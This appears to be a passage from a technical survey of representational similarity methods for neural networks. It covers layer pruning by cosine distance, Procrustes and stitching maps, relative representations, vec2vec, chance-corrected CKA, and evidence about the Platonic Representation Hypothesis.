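*Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence that the match can survive. It compares text encoders, including three built on the language model BERT. In 99 to 100 percent of searches, a text's vector from one of these three, without any conversion, identified the same text among 8,192 candidate vectors from another. This worked even though the two vectors for a text had average cosines of only 0.38 to 0.68. Between encoders built on different models, the average cosine was about zero and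 the search almost never succeeded.

### Removing the layers that turn a vector least

If a run of layers hardly changes a token's vector, a model might work without those layers. Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, tested this using the angle between the vector entering a run of *n* layers and the vector leaving it:

$$d = \frac{1}{\pi}\arccos\frac{x^{(\ell)}\cdot x^{(\ell+n)}}{\|x^{(\ell)}\|\,\|x^{(\ell+n)}\|}$$

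This distance is 0 if the direction stays the same and 0.5 if it turns by a right angle. For example, if a vector enters at (30, 40) and the layers add (−4, 3), it leaves at (26, 43). The cosine between the two vectors is 0.995, so the angle is 5.7 degrees and the distance is 0.03.

They averaged the distance over many texts, using each text's last token because only its vector depends on the whole text. They then removed the run of *n* layers with the smallest average distance, connected the layers on either side, and usually fine-tuned the model a little to repair the damage.

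Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, stayed nearly level as more layers were removed, then dropped abruptly to chance. The drop came after 45 to 55 percent of the layers were removed in the Llama-2 models, 35 percent in Mistral-7B, 25 percent in Phi-2 and 20 percent in the Qwen models.

*ShortGPT* (Men, Xu and colleagues, 2024) scored each layer separately as one minus the average cosine similarity between its input and output vectors, then removed the layers with the lowest scores. Removing 10 of the 40 layers in Llama-2-13B lowered its MMLU score from 55.0 to 54.7 in the paper's results table, although the introduction gives the score after removal as 52.2. The model's average score over 13 benchmarks fell from 55.1 to 50.5.

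Removing layers harmed other abilities much more. When Men and colleagues removed about a quarter of Llama-2-7B, its MMLU score fell by less than two points, but its score for summarising news articles fell from 19.4 to 0.7. Gromov and colleagues found that Llama-2-70B got worse at school mathematics and common-sense reasoning as soon as they removed any layers.

It is also unclear how much the angle contributed to the good results. Gromov and colleagues tried simply removing the deepest layers, except the last. This did badly without fine-tuning, but after fine-tuning the two methods did about equally well. The smallest angles were mostly in the deeper layers, so the two methods often remove similar layers.

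### When a small turn matters

Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity*, prove that the angle can be a misleading measure of a layer's importance. For any set of labelled texts, they can construct a transformer that classifies every text correctly, but gets every one wrong when the layer that turns its vectors least is removed. That layer makes a small change that later layers amplify, while the other layers make large changes in directions that don't affect the output. An angle weights all directions equally, whereas the pullback metric described earlier would give more weight to the small change.

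Similarly, layer 16 of OLMo, a real language model, hardly changes the vectors' direction, but removing it lowers accuracy by 66 percent on average over ten datasets. Across the 28 middle layers of three models, the correlation between a layer's cosine score and the accuracy lost by removing it had a strength of only 0.46 in Pythia, 0.23 in Mistral and 0.15 in OLMo.

Hinostroza and colleagues also report that cosine gave a layer the wrong rank in 93.8 percent of cases, or 53.6 percent counting only the larger errors. An exact match is a very strict test, since ranking 28 layers at random would give the wrong rank 96.4 percent of the time. The correlations are better evidence against cosine.

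The effect of removing a layer also depends on the task. Removing OLMo's layer 14 reduced its accuracy by about 41 percent on a mathematics dataset and about 1 percent on a programming one. Hinostroza and colleagues therefore remove each layer in turn and measure the accuracy directly, which is much slower than measuring an angle. With layers chosen this way, Llama-3-8B kept more than 75 percent accuracy on the common-sense test with 22 percent of its layers removed. Some of the damage that Gromov and colleagues saw on reasoning tasks may therefore have come from removing the wrong layers.

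Results also vary between models. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SimDiff*, found that when they used cosine similarity to choose which layers to remove, Llama-2-7B got worse gradually, but Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B collapsed suddenly. They suspect part of the problem is that cosine ignores the size of a layer's contribution, so they combine it with a measure of size. With a quarter of the layers removed, the better version of their method kept 91.4 percent of Llama-2-7B's average score, and ShortGPT kept 88.5 percent. But this advantage came entirely from one of the ten benchmarks, a test of resolving pronouns, on which the pruned model did far better than the original. On the other nine, ShortGPT's average was about one point higher.

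Even when a vector keeps almost the same direction all the way to the last layer, the model's predictions can change considerably. He, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying When Pruning Works via Representation Hierarchies*, show that if a small change Δ has a part $\Delta_\perp$ at right angles to the vector *h*, then

$$1 - \cos \approx \frac{\|\Delta_\perp\|^2}{2\,\|h\|^2}$$

In the example above, the layers added a vector one tenth as long as the original, so the formula gives ½ × 0.1² = 0.005. Because the formula squares the relative length, even a moderate change gives a tiny value.

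The token scores computed from the last vector can also keep nearly the same direction. Suppose two tokens have scores of 20 and 19, which pruning changes to 19 and 20. The cosine between the two pairs of scores is 0.999, but the first token's probability falls from 0.73 to 0.27, because the softmax function depends on the differences between scores. The average benchmark scores for a pruned version of Mistral-7B show how much this can matter:

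| Layers removed | Multiple choice | Generating text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.3 | 22.3 |
| 8 attention layers | 69.8 | 13.2 |
| 8 MLP layers | 64.3 | 0.8 |

Each full transformer layer consists of an attention layer and an MLP layer. To answer a multiple-choice question, a model only has to compare a few options once. To generate text, it chooses from the whole vocabulary repeatedly, and each choice becomes part of its input, so errors can accumulate. This can't be the whole explanation, because Gromov and colleagues' pruned Llama-2-70B stayed accurate on MMLU even when it had to write out its reasoning before answering.

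Scores that compare whole layers can mislead in the same way. Garcia (2026), in *No Free Swap*, tested two ways of choosing one layer to remove from Qwen3-8B. Removing the layer chosen with CKA raised the model's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by 9.6 percent. The increase was only 2.5 percent when the layer was chosen by swapping pairs of layers and measuring how much the output changed.

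### Fitting a map between two spaces

Two models trained separately usually have no shared axes. A researcher can still compare their vectors for one input by fitting a map from one space to the other, using inputs that both models have processed. If the map is a rotation *Q*, fitted by the Procrustes method, the leftover error for input *i* is

$$e_i = \|x_i Q - y_i\|$$

For the toy layers A and B, the error is zero for every input. For A and C, after centring, it is 3 for every input, because the stretch moves each corner of the rectangle outwards by 3. The squares of these four errors add up to 36, and the square root of that total is the Procrustes distance of 6 found earlier. A rotation fitted on other inputs could give the same total by placing the cat, the dog and the truck exactly and missing the bus by 6. The separate errors are therefore needed to distinguish a general stretch from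 one misplaced input.

A more flexible map leaves smaller errors, which can be misleading. A linear map can send the dog and the truck from layer A to any two points in another layer, so a perfect fit for those two inputs is guaranteed and isn't evidence that the layers are similar. The bus does test the fit, because its vector in A, (3, 4), is the sum of the dog's and the truck's, and a linear map must send it to the sum of their new positions. The bus's vector in layer C is that sum, (9, 0) + (0, 4) = (9, 4). Researchers should fit the map on many more inputs than there are units, then measure the errors on inputs they didn't use for fitting.

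*Model stitching* tests whether one network can use another's vectors. It connects the early layers of one network to the later layers of another through a trained map, then measures how well the combined network performs. One common way to train the map is to make the mapped vectors match the second network's own vectors. Another is to make the combined network's final output match the correct answer or the second network's answer.

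*Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) argues that matching vectors can be too strict, because it penalises differences that don't affect later layers, while matching outputs can be too lenient, because the map can exploit quirks in how the second network makes decisions. As a compromise, it proposes requiring the map to reproduce the second network's activations in every layer from the join to the second-to-last.

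A map trained on correct answers can also learn part of the task. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) suggests estimating how much by stitching from a network with random weights. If that works nearly as well as stitching from the trained network, the good performance is weak evidence of what the trained network had learned.

### Describing an input by its distances to anchors

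Vectors from two models can also be compared without a map. Both models process the same few inputs, called *anchors*, and every other input is then described in each model by its similarities to the anchors. Luca Moschella and co-authors introduced these *relative representations* in *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication* (2022). Edelman's theory of vision had already described new shapes by their similarities to a few reference shapes.

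With the cat and the dog as anchors, and Euclidean distance as the measure of similarity, each input becomes a pair of numbers, its distance to the cat and its distance to the dog:

| Input | Layer A | Layer B | Layer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | (0, 3) | (0, 3) | (0, 9) |
| dog | (3, 0) | (3, 0) | (9, 0) |
| truck | (4, 5) | (4, 5) | (4, 9.85) |
| bus | (5, 4) | (5, 4) | (9.85, 4) |

These values are two columns of each layer's dissimilarity matrix. An input's values in one layer can now be subtracted from its values in another, even though layers A and B have different numbers of units. Between A and B, the difference is zero for every input. Between A and C, it is 6 for both the cat and the dog, and 4.85 for both the truck and the bus.

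Two anchors aren't enough to fix the truck's position, because a truck at (0, −4) in layer A would have the same two distances as the real one at (0, 4). A third anchor not in line with the other two would distinguish the two positions. In a space with *n* dimensions, *n* + 1 suitably placed anchors fix every position.

Moschella and co-authors used cosine similarity in place of distance, so rotating or uniformly scaling a space doesn't change an input's relative representation. If the later layers of one network are trained on relative representations, they can therefore accept input from another network that uses the same anchors, without a fitted map. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) reports that this works between networks with different random seeds or architectures. It also works between languages if the anchors are matching texts in both.

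Cosine and Euclidean distances can both change under an uneven stretch like the one between A and C. To avoid this, Yu, Inal and colleagues (2025), in *Connecting Neural Models Latent Geometries with Relative Geodesic Representations*, measure distance using the outputs of the later layers. They draw a straight line from an input's vector to an anchor's, divide it into short steps, and pass each point through those layers. The distance is the total length of the path that the outputs trace. If the layers after C divide its first activation by 3 and otherwise work like those after A, the input's distances to the anchors are the same in A and C.

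Finding the true geodesic would take a lot of computation. For 100 images from each of two datasets, eight steps along the straight line were enough to rank the pairs of images in almost the same order as the geodesic distance would, with rank correlations of at least 0.99. With 100 anchors, this approximation still requires running the later layers about 800 times for each input.

Yu and colleagues report better matching and stitching than with earlier methods, both for autoencoders (networks trained to reconstruct their inputs) and for large vision models. For the vision models, they first had to train extra layers to produce an output, and in one version these layers were classifiers. Some of the agreement may therefore come from the shared categories, as with Laakso and Cottrell's colour networks.

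### Matching without paired inputs

Anchors and fitted maps both need inputs that the two models have in common. *Gromov–Wasserstein* matching does without them. It looks for a way to pair the points in one space with the points in another so that the distances within each space agree:

$$\min_T \sum_{i,j,k,l} \big(d^X_{ik} - d^Y_{jl}\big)^2\, T_{ij}\, T_{kl}$$

Here $d^X_{ik}$ is the distance between points *i* and *k* in the first space, $d^Y_{jl}$ is the distance between points *j* and *l* in the second, and $T_{ij}$ is the share of point *i* that the method assigns to point *j*.

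If we remove the labels from toy layers A and B, four of the 24 possible one-to-one pairings fit perfectly because the rectangle is symmetric, so the fit can't tell us which is correct. For A and C, the pairing that fits best is wrong. With the correct pairing, the squared differences over the six distances add up to 119. Swapping the dog and the truck reduces the total to 99 because it matches the rectangles' short sides.

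In the same 2025 paper, Jha and colleagues introduced *vec2vec*, which translates vectors from one text encoder to another without any paired texts. One small network converts each encoder's vectors into a shared space, and another converts them back out. The training has four goals:

- A second network, trained to tell translated vectors from real ones, should not be able to do so.
- Converting a vector into the shared space and back should return the original.
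- Translating a vector to the other encoder and back should also return the original.
- The dot products between vectors should stay the same after translation.

They trained it on vectors from two separate sets of a million short texts, then tested it on new texts in groups of 8,192. Across the 20 combinations of five encoders, the translated vector had an average cosine similarity of 0.74 to 0.92 with the correct one, and was closer to it than to any other vector in the group 82 to 100 percent of the time. The vectors barely needed translation in the six combinations that involved only BERT-based encoders, but they did need it in the other 14.

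The average cosine often hides complete failure on individual inputs. For translation between two of the encoders, known as GTR and GTE, Jha and colleagues compared vec2vec with Gromov–Wasserstein matching:

| Method | Average cosine | Correct text closest | Average rank of correct text |
|---|---|---|---|
| vec2vec | 0.87 | 93% | 2.3 |
| Gromov–Wasserstein | 0.85 | 0% | 3,071 |

The two methods' cosines are almost the same, although one method nearly always found the right text and the other did only a little better than guessing. Guessing would give an average rank of about 4,096. The cosines are probably so similar because of the crowding described earlier, which can give even unrelated texts high cosines.

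The same thing happened to vec2vec on medical records, which were very different from its training texts. When it translated from GTR to another encoder, E5, the average cosine hardly changed, from 0.83 to 0.82, but the share of texts it matched correctly fell from 84 to 1 percent. Translation also worked less well for CLIP, a model trained on images and text. At best, vec2vec matched 35 percent of texts correctly when translating into CLIP's space and 72 percent when translating out of it.

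Vec2vec was trained without data on which vectors belonged together, so its flexible networks couldn't create agreement simply by fitting the correct pairs. Training was unstable, and Jha and colleagues kept the best of several attempts for each combination.

Dar (2025), in *mini-vec2vec*, replaced the networks with a map that is close to a rotation. His method clusters each encoder's vectors, matches clusters across encoders by comparing the similarities among each encoder's clusters, and uses the matched clusters as anchors. He reports that it matches or outperforms vec2vec with 60,000 vectors instead of two million. A rotation preserves every distance between vectors, so it can align the encoders only if they already arrange texts in similar ways.

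## Chance agreement and the claim that large models converge

The success of vec2vec suggests that separately trained text encoders arrange texts in similar ways. A broader claim is that AI models of many kinds are converging towards one shared arrangement as they become more capable. Researchers test this claim by comparing similarity scores across models of different sizes. These comparisons can mislead them, because two unrelated representations can score well by chance, and for some scores the chance level rises with model size.

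### Why unrelated layers score above zero

Suppose two layers have *n* units each and process the same *m* inputs, but every activation is drawn independently from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The layers' activations are unrelated, so a similarity score should be close to zero. Linear CKA, which compares the layers' Gram matrices, can be far above zero.

The diagonals of the Gram matrices are responsible. They hold each input's dot product with itself, which is about *n* for every input in both layers. The other entries are positive about as often as negative, so their products nearly cancel when CKA multiplies the two matrices entry by entry. That leaves the *m* diagonal products, which add up to about *mn*². In the denominator the other entries don't cancel, because CKA squares them first, and they contribute another *m*²*n*. The score is therefore roughly

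$$\text{CKA} \approx \frac{mn^2}{mn^2 + m^2n} = \frac{n/m}{1 + n/m}$$

With 1,000 units and 1,000 inputs, this is about 0.5, and with 8,000 units and the same number of inputs it is about 0.89. Bringing it down to 0.01 with 1,000 units would take 99,000 inputs.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, explain the same effect through covariances between individual units. If two layers are unrelated, the covariance between a unit in one and a unit in the other is zero on average, but in a sample of *m* inputs it is rarely exactly zero. For units with variance 1, its expected square is 1/(*m* − 1). CKA adds up these squares over all pairs of units, and wider layers have more pairs.

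Real activations vary far more in some directions than in others, so a layer behaves as if it had fewer units, which lowers the chance level. But when Gröger and colleagues compared image models from the same family on 1,024 images, the CKA score needed to beat chance still rose with the models' combined width (a correlation of 0.88).

Width also inflates the score of layers that are related. Suppose the CKA between two layers would be 0.25 with unlimited inputs, and the activations are otherwise random as before. With as many units as inputs, the measured score would be about 0.63, and with eight times as many units it would be about 0.92. Gröger and colleagues prove that in this setting CKA approaches 1 as the layers get wider and the number of inputs stays fixed.

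Mutual *k*-nearest neighbours has a much lower chance level. With *m* inputs, each of an input's *k* nearest neighbours in one layer has a *k*/(*m* − 1) chance of also being among that input's *k* nearest neighbours in an unrelated layer. For ten neighbours and 1,000 inputs, the expected score is 10/999, or about 0.01, however wide the layers are. RSA also stays near zero in Gröger and colleagues' simulations, because it leaves out the diagonal of the distance matrix and computes a correlation, which subtracts the average distance.

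### The best of many layer pairs

Researchers usually don't know which layers of two models correspond, so they often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. If scores between unrelated layers follow a bell curve, the highest of 100 is typically 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest of 1,000 is 3.2 above it. Deeper models have more layer pairs, so their reported score is higher even when no two layers are related.

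For the random activations above, the effect on CKA is tiny. With 1,000 units and 1,000 inputs, the standard deviation of the chance scores is below 0.001, so the highest of 1,000 scores is still about 0.5. For mutual nearest neighbours, the highest would be roughly 0.013 instead of 0.010.

Trained networks may be affected more, because chance levels differ between their layers and the highest score tends to come from a pair with a high chance level. But adjacent layers are often similar, so 1,000 layer pairs amount to fewer than 1,000 independent tries. Deeper models also tend to be wider, so the effects of depth and width both favour larger models.

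### Shuffling the inputs

Gröger and colleagues correct for width and depth together by measuring how well the same two models score when their inputs don't match:

1. Score every pair of layers and take the maximum, or whatever other summary the study reports.
2. Shuffle the rows of the second model's activation matrices, using the same new order in every layer, and repeat step 1. This might pair one model's vector for the cat with the other's vector for the bus, but it doesn't change the distances inside either model.
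3. Repeat step 2 with a few hundred random orders.
4. Sort the real maximum together with the shuffled ones. The value 95 percent of the way up the list becomes the new zero point, *c*.
5. Rescale the real maximum *s* so that *c* becomes 0 and a perfect score remains 1:

$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s - c}{1 - c},\; 0\right)$$

Rescaling scores so that the zero point maps to 0 and a perfect score stays at 1 lowers a CKA of 0.60 to 0.17 when the zero point is 0.52. The same rescaling lowers a neighbour score of 0.16 only to 0.15, because its zero point is 0.013.

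If the models are unrelated, the corrected score is above zero at most 5 percent of the time. This guarantee requires the inputs to be interchangeable. Inputs that include several frames from one video are not, so researchers would have to keep such groups intact when shuffling.

The toy layers A and C have a CKA of 0.65. Over all 24 possible orders of C's rows, the average CKA is 0.53, and eight of the wrong orders give 0.86 or 0.95. C is just A with one axis stretched, but with only four inputs, a score of 0.65 is no evidence that they are related.

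### Estimates without the bias

Another option is to change the formula. Debiased CKA, which corrects for the diagonals, gives unrelated layers a score of about zero on average. In Gröger and colleagues' simulations, it agreed closely with the shuffling method for a single pair of layers. But each similarity measure needs its own debiased formula, and debiasing a single comparison doesn't correct for picking the highest score from many comparisons.

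Debiased CKA still has some bias. Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Centered Kernel Distance*, prove that CKA has no exactly unbiased estimator, and neither does the squared Procrustes distance. They study a related quantity that does have one, the *centered kernel distance* (CKD):

$$\text{CKD}^2 = \langle K, K\rangle + \langle L, L\rangle - 2\langle K, L\rangle$$

*K* and *L* are the two centred Gram matrices, each divided by its layer's number of units, and ⟨*K*, *L*⟩ is the average product of their matching entries. For A and C, ⟨*K*, *K*⟩ is 5.27, ⟨*L*, *L*⟩ is 106.52 and ⟨*K*, *L*⟩ is 15.39, so CKD² is 5.27 + 106.52 − 2 × 15.39 ≈ 81 and CKD is about 9. CKA uses the same three averages, but divides ⟨*K*, *L*⟩ by the square root of the product of the other two.

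This direct calculation is biased because it includes terms that compare an input with itself, or a unit with itself. The unbiased version skips those terms. Xiong and colleagues also prove a limit on its error that depends on

$$\varepsilon = \frac{1}{\text{inputs}} + \frac{1}{\text{units in } X} + \frac{1}{\text{units in } Y}$$

With 200 inputs and 100 units from each system, ε is 0.025. Increasing the inputs to 10,000 lowers it only to 0.020, while doubling the units lowers it to 0.015. The paper therefore advises neuroscientists to record about as many neurons as stimuli. This advice matters less for artificial networks, where researchers can usually record every unit.

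Xiong and colleagues object that a zero point found by resampling doesn't remove the bias from sampling inputs and neurons. But CKD only estimates how far apart two representations are. It is zero when they have the same geometry but has no fixed value when they are unrelated, so it doesn't show whether they are more alike than chance.

CKD also depends on scale, which Xiong and colleagues list as a limitation. Doubling every activation in A gives a representation at a distance of 6.9 from A, not much less than the distance of 9 between A and C. CKD is therefore awkward for comparing models whose activations differ greatly in size.

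### A shared representation of reality

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, proposed that deep networks are converging towards a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's theory that the things we perceive are imperfect copies of ideal forms. According to the hypothesis, a photograph and its caption are both partial records of the same world, and sufficiently capable models could recover the same structure from either.

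Huh and colleagues surveyed earlier evidence that networks were becoming more alike, then compared vision models with language models. This comparison has to treat an image and its caption as the same input, with the vision model given the image and the language model given the caption. They used 1,024 pairs from Wikipedia and compared each pair's ten nearest neighbours in the two models. Language models that were better at predicting text shared more neighbours with vision models, but there was only a weak trend when similarity was measured with CKA.

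Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, repeated the test with the vision model DINOv2 and the 3-billion-parameter language model OpenLLaMA and got a score of 0.135. On average, the two models shared between one and two of an input's ten neighbours. The score is well above the chance level of 0.01 but far below the maximum of 1.

### What survives the correction

Gröger and colleagues repeated the comparison with 12 language models and 17 vision models, or 204 pairs, on the same kind of Wikipedia data. The language models came from the BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families, which date from 2022 and 2023. The models' widths ranged from about a fifth of the number of inputs to eight times that number. At those widths, random activations would give CKA scores from 0.16 to 0.89.

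They then calculated how strongly each similarity score correlated with the language model's capability, before and after the correction:

| Score | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA with a Gaussian kernel | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours, *k* = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours, *k* = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
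| CKNNA, *k* = 10 | 0.87 | 0.87 |

The first four scores use the distances or dot products between all pairs of inputs, and Gröger and colleagues conclude that the trend in these scores largely disappears. That fits debiased CKA, but correlations of 0.35 to 0.45 still show a trend, though a weaker one. The Procrustes figures come from a smaller set of 48 pairs. Debiasing alone left CKA with a correlation of 0.65, probably because debiasing doesn't correct for choosing the best layers.

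After the correction, all 204 pairs of models were still significantly more alike than expected by chance on both kinds of score. However, more capable models no longer looked clearly more alike on the global scores.

Gröger and colleagues tested whether models that agree on which inputs are neighbours also agree on how far apart those neighbours are. They used CKA with a very narrow Gaussian kernel, which gives weight only to inputs that are extremely close together. The raw scores were near 1, but after the correction, most pairs of models scored no better than chance. They therefore propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, named after Plato's student, in which models converge on which inputs are near each other but not on the distances between them.

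The narrow-kernel test is weak evidence about distances. The usual procedure scales activation vectors to length 1, and two such vectors at a distance of 0.5 would have a kernel value of only about 0.000004. Each input therefore has a kernel value near 0 with practically every other input. This explains the raw scores near 1 and leaves the test very little information about distances.

### Who is related, and how closely

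*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the Aristotelian argument compares scores that differ in two ways. Mutual nearest neighbours is local and ignores exact distances, whereas CKA is global and uses numerical similarities. Either difference could explain the contrast between their trends. To separate the two, the researchers needed a global score that ignores exact distances.

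They used the *minimum spanning tree*. To build one, we go through all pairs of the *m* inputs from closest to farthest, and link each pair unless a chain of earlier links already connects them. The tree is finished after *m* − 1 links, when all the inputs are connected. The score is the share of links that two models' trees have in common. By chance this would be 2/*m*, or about 0.002 for 1,024 inputs, regardless of the models' width.

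In layer A, the first two links are cat–dog and truck–bus, both of length 3. The cat–truck link, of length 4, then joins the two pairs. In layer C, the shortest links are cat–truck and dog–bus, and cat–dog joins them. Ties go to whichever input comes first in the table. The trees share two of their three links, so the score is 0.67, although A and C have no nearest neighbours in common.

You et al. tested 204 pairs from the same families of models, with the same shuffling correction. Tree overlap was significant for every pair and generally rose with model size, as neighbour overlap did. The two scores had a rank correlation of 0.968 across the pairs. You et al. conclude that convergence extends beyond local neighbourhoods to the structure that connects the whole data set.

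However, the tree is less global than this suggests. It always links each input to its nearest neighbour, and at most two inputs can share such a link, so at least half of its links are between nearest neighbours. The two scores should therefore rise together. You et al. acknowledge that individual links may be short, and they use "global" to mean that the links together connect every input.

### Requiring the distances to agree

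Next, You and colleagues kept the same links but gave each shared link a weight that depends on how well the two models agree on its length:

$$w = \exp\left(-\frac{|\log d_X - \log d_Y|}{\tau}\right)$$

Here $d_X$ and $d_Y$ are the link's lengths in the two models, after dividing each model's distances by their 90th percentile. A smaller τ makes the test stricter. If the lengths differ by 10 percent, the weight is 0.91 at τ = 1, 0.39 at τ = 0.1 and almost zero at τ = 0.01.

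On average, the corrected neighbour score kept 85.6 percent of its original value at τ = 1, 39.2 percent at τ = 0.1 and 5.8 percent at τ = 0.01. The tree score kept 83.0, 34.9 and 5.5 percent. The results at τ = 1 and τ = 0.1 are about what we would expect if the lengths of shared links typically differed by 10 to 20 percent. This is closer agreement than a reader might expect from the phrase "no alignment of distances". Some of it is inevitable, though, because a link that is short in both models can't differ much in length.

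The scores had to fall as the test became stricter, so You and colleagues also measured whether larger models still scored higher. These are the average rank correlations between a model's size and its corrected score, calculated within each family of models:

| Models that vary in size | Links compared | Links only | τ = 1 | τ = 0.1 | τ = 0.01 | τ = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | neighbours | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
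| Language | tree | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.13 |
| Vision | neighbours | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.36 |
| Vision | tree | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.59 | −0.17 |

The trend weakens in every row, and the local and global rows are similar until the strictest setting. This supports You and colleagues' main point that exact distances matter more than scale. They found the same pattern with cosine similarity instead of distance, with distances adjusted for the local shape of the data, and with 143 pairs of video and language models.

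The strictest column is weak evidence about distances, though. Two models with a neighbour score of 0.135 share about 1,400 neighbour links, and at τ = 0.0001 the average score falls to less than a thousandth of its original value. This is equivalent to about one perfectly matching link, so noise could easily hide any trend. The column for τ = 0.1 is more informative. There, the trend with language-model size fell by roughly half or more, while the trend with vision-model size was still above 0.7. Larger vision models may therefore be approaching language models in their distances too, at least approximately.

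### What "converge" could mean

In its strongest sense, convergence would mean that distances in different models become proportional, so that one representation could be rotated and scaled to fit another. The corrected global scores give little support for this. Gröger and colleagues' result supports a weaker sense, in which an input's nearest neighbours become more similar across models as the models improve. In You and colleagues' version, the links that connect the whole set also become more similar, but the lengths of those links less so. A rising score in either sense doesn't show that the models are heading for complete agreement, since it could level off far below 1.

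The score also depends on the size of the collection searched for neighbours. Among 1,024 images, the ten nearest are the closest 1 percent, and they may not be very similar to the original. Koepke and colleagues searched much larger collections, which contain closer matches. With 15 million images and captions, the score for DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA fell from 0.135 to 0.008. For a photograph of a car, the nearest images in a vision model might show cars in the same pose, while the nearest captions in a language model might describe the same make of car.

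Pairs of models trained on the same kind of data kept their agreement as the collection grew, so the fall is not a general effect of large collections. Agreement between vision and language also held steady when the number of neighbours grew in proportion to the collection, at 1 percent of its size. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the models share broad categories but arrange the members of each category differently. On their reading, the "local" agreement that remains after the shuffling correction reflects only those broad categories.

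They also found that the trend with language-model capability levels off for recent models. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) report in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* that the trend continues if the captions are clean and informative enough. Both findings can hold if richer captions improve agreement on broad categories but not on details. Herbst and colleagues likewise find much less agreement between vision and language models than between models of the same kind.

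One possible cause of the shared structure is that objects have the same attributes whether we see them or read about them. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, propose that models encode these attributes as directions in activation space. The researchers extracted such directions with sparse autoencoders, and the resulting features often matched better across vision and language than the original activations did. They also found that language models agree more on common words than on rare ones, and attribute the difference to a lack of training data on rare words.

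*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) suggests a more modest reading of the hypothesis, in which models converge on a shared statistical model of whatever structure generates their data. It argues that similarity scores can't establish what the models represent, because the scores only measure what varies together. A vision model might group beach photographs by their colours, and a language model might group the captions by their mentions of holidays. The nearest neighbours would match across the two models even though the models didn't represent the same thing.

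## Tests of whether similarity scores track what networks do

A similarity score describes how two layers arrange a particular set of inputs. Researchers often conclude from it that the two networks work alike, which the score alone can't establish. The claim is also vague, because networks that "work alike" might give the same outputs, share a design and a training method, or respond to the same features of the input. Tests of the scores have used all three meanings, and a score can do well on one and badly on another.

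### Two ways to test a measure

Nobody has an independent measure of how similar two representations are, so a test needs a substitute. One option is to check whether pairs of networks with higher similarity scores also produce more similar outputs on the same inputs. The other is to create differences deliberately, for example by training some networks on correct labels and others on random ones. Pairs from the same group should then score higher than pairs from different groups. Kornblith and colleagues' layer-matching test uses the same principle, with depth as the known difference.

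Researchers can test a similarity measure against differences in networks' outputs or differences in their training, but both tests have weaknesses. Two networks can reach the same outputs in different ways, so a measure that reports a difference between them may be correct. Networks with different training may not differ internally in the way the experimenter expects.

*ReSi*, a benchmark presented at the ICLR conference in 2025, uses both options. It tests 24 measures on seven datasets and 14 network architectures. Seven of the architectures process images, three process text and four process graphs (sets of linked items).

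| Test | What differs between the representations | What a good measure should do |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | random seed | give lower similarity when accuracy differs more |
| Outputs | random seed | give lower similarity when predictions differ more |
| Labels | share of random labels in training | score pairs within a group higher |
| Shortcuts | how reliably an added clue reveals the label | score pairs within a group higher |
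| Augmentation | how much the training data was altered | score pairs within a group higher |
| Layers | depth within one network | score nearby layers higher than distant ones |

No measure was best for all of language, images and graphs. Linear CKA ranked first for language, eighth for images and 11th for graphs. *k*-NN Jaccard similarity, which few researchers use, ranked first for images. Distance correlation was the most consistent, ranking third for graphs and second for both language and images.

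The results for one image classifier, ResNet-18, show how much the choice of test matters:

| Measure | Outputs | Labels | Shortcuts | Augmentation | Layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.30 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| RSA | 0.12 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Procrustes | 0.24 | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| Linear regression | 0.21 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.55 |
| *k*-NN Jaccard | 0.36 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.55 |
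| SVCCA | 0.21 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

The figures for outputs and layers are rank correlations. The other three columns show how well the measure separates the groups, where 1 means perfect separation.

Most of these measures detected the deliberate differences much better than the differences in outputs, partly because the networks in the output test differed only in their random seeds, which left little to detect. Measures that detect deliberate differences well in one network don't always do so in another. In the shortcut test, CKA scored 1.00 on ResNet-18 but 0.38 on the language model BERT, and no measure scored above 0.64 on BERT.

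Scaling both activation matrices to the same size before calculating the Procrustes distance also changed its rank, which improved for images but worsened for language and graphs.

### Behaviour and origin

Bo, Soni and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence*, compared a more varied set of networks. They used 19 image models, including convolutional networks, transformers and some untrained networks with random weights. For each of 20 image datasets, they trained a linear classifier on each model's activations, usually from the second-to-last layer. They then compared the classifiers' predictions and errors, and correlated this similarity in behaviour with each similarity score:

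| Score | Correlation with behaviour |
|---|---|
| Procrustes | 0.70 |
| Linear CKA | 0.66 |
| RSA | 0.53 |
| Linear regression | 0.30 |
| CCA | 0.22 |

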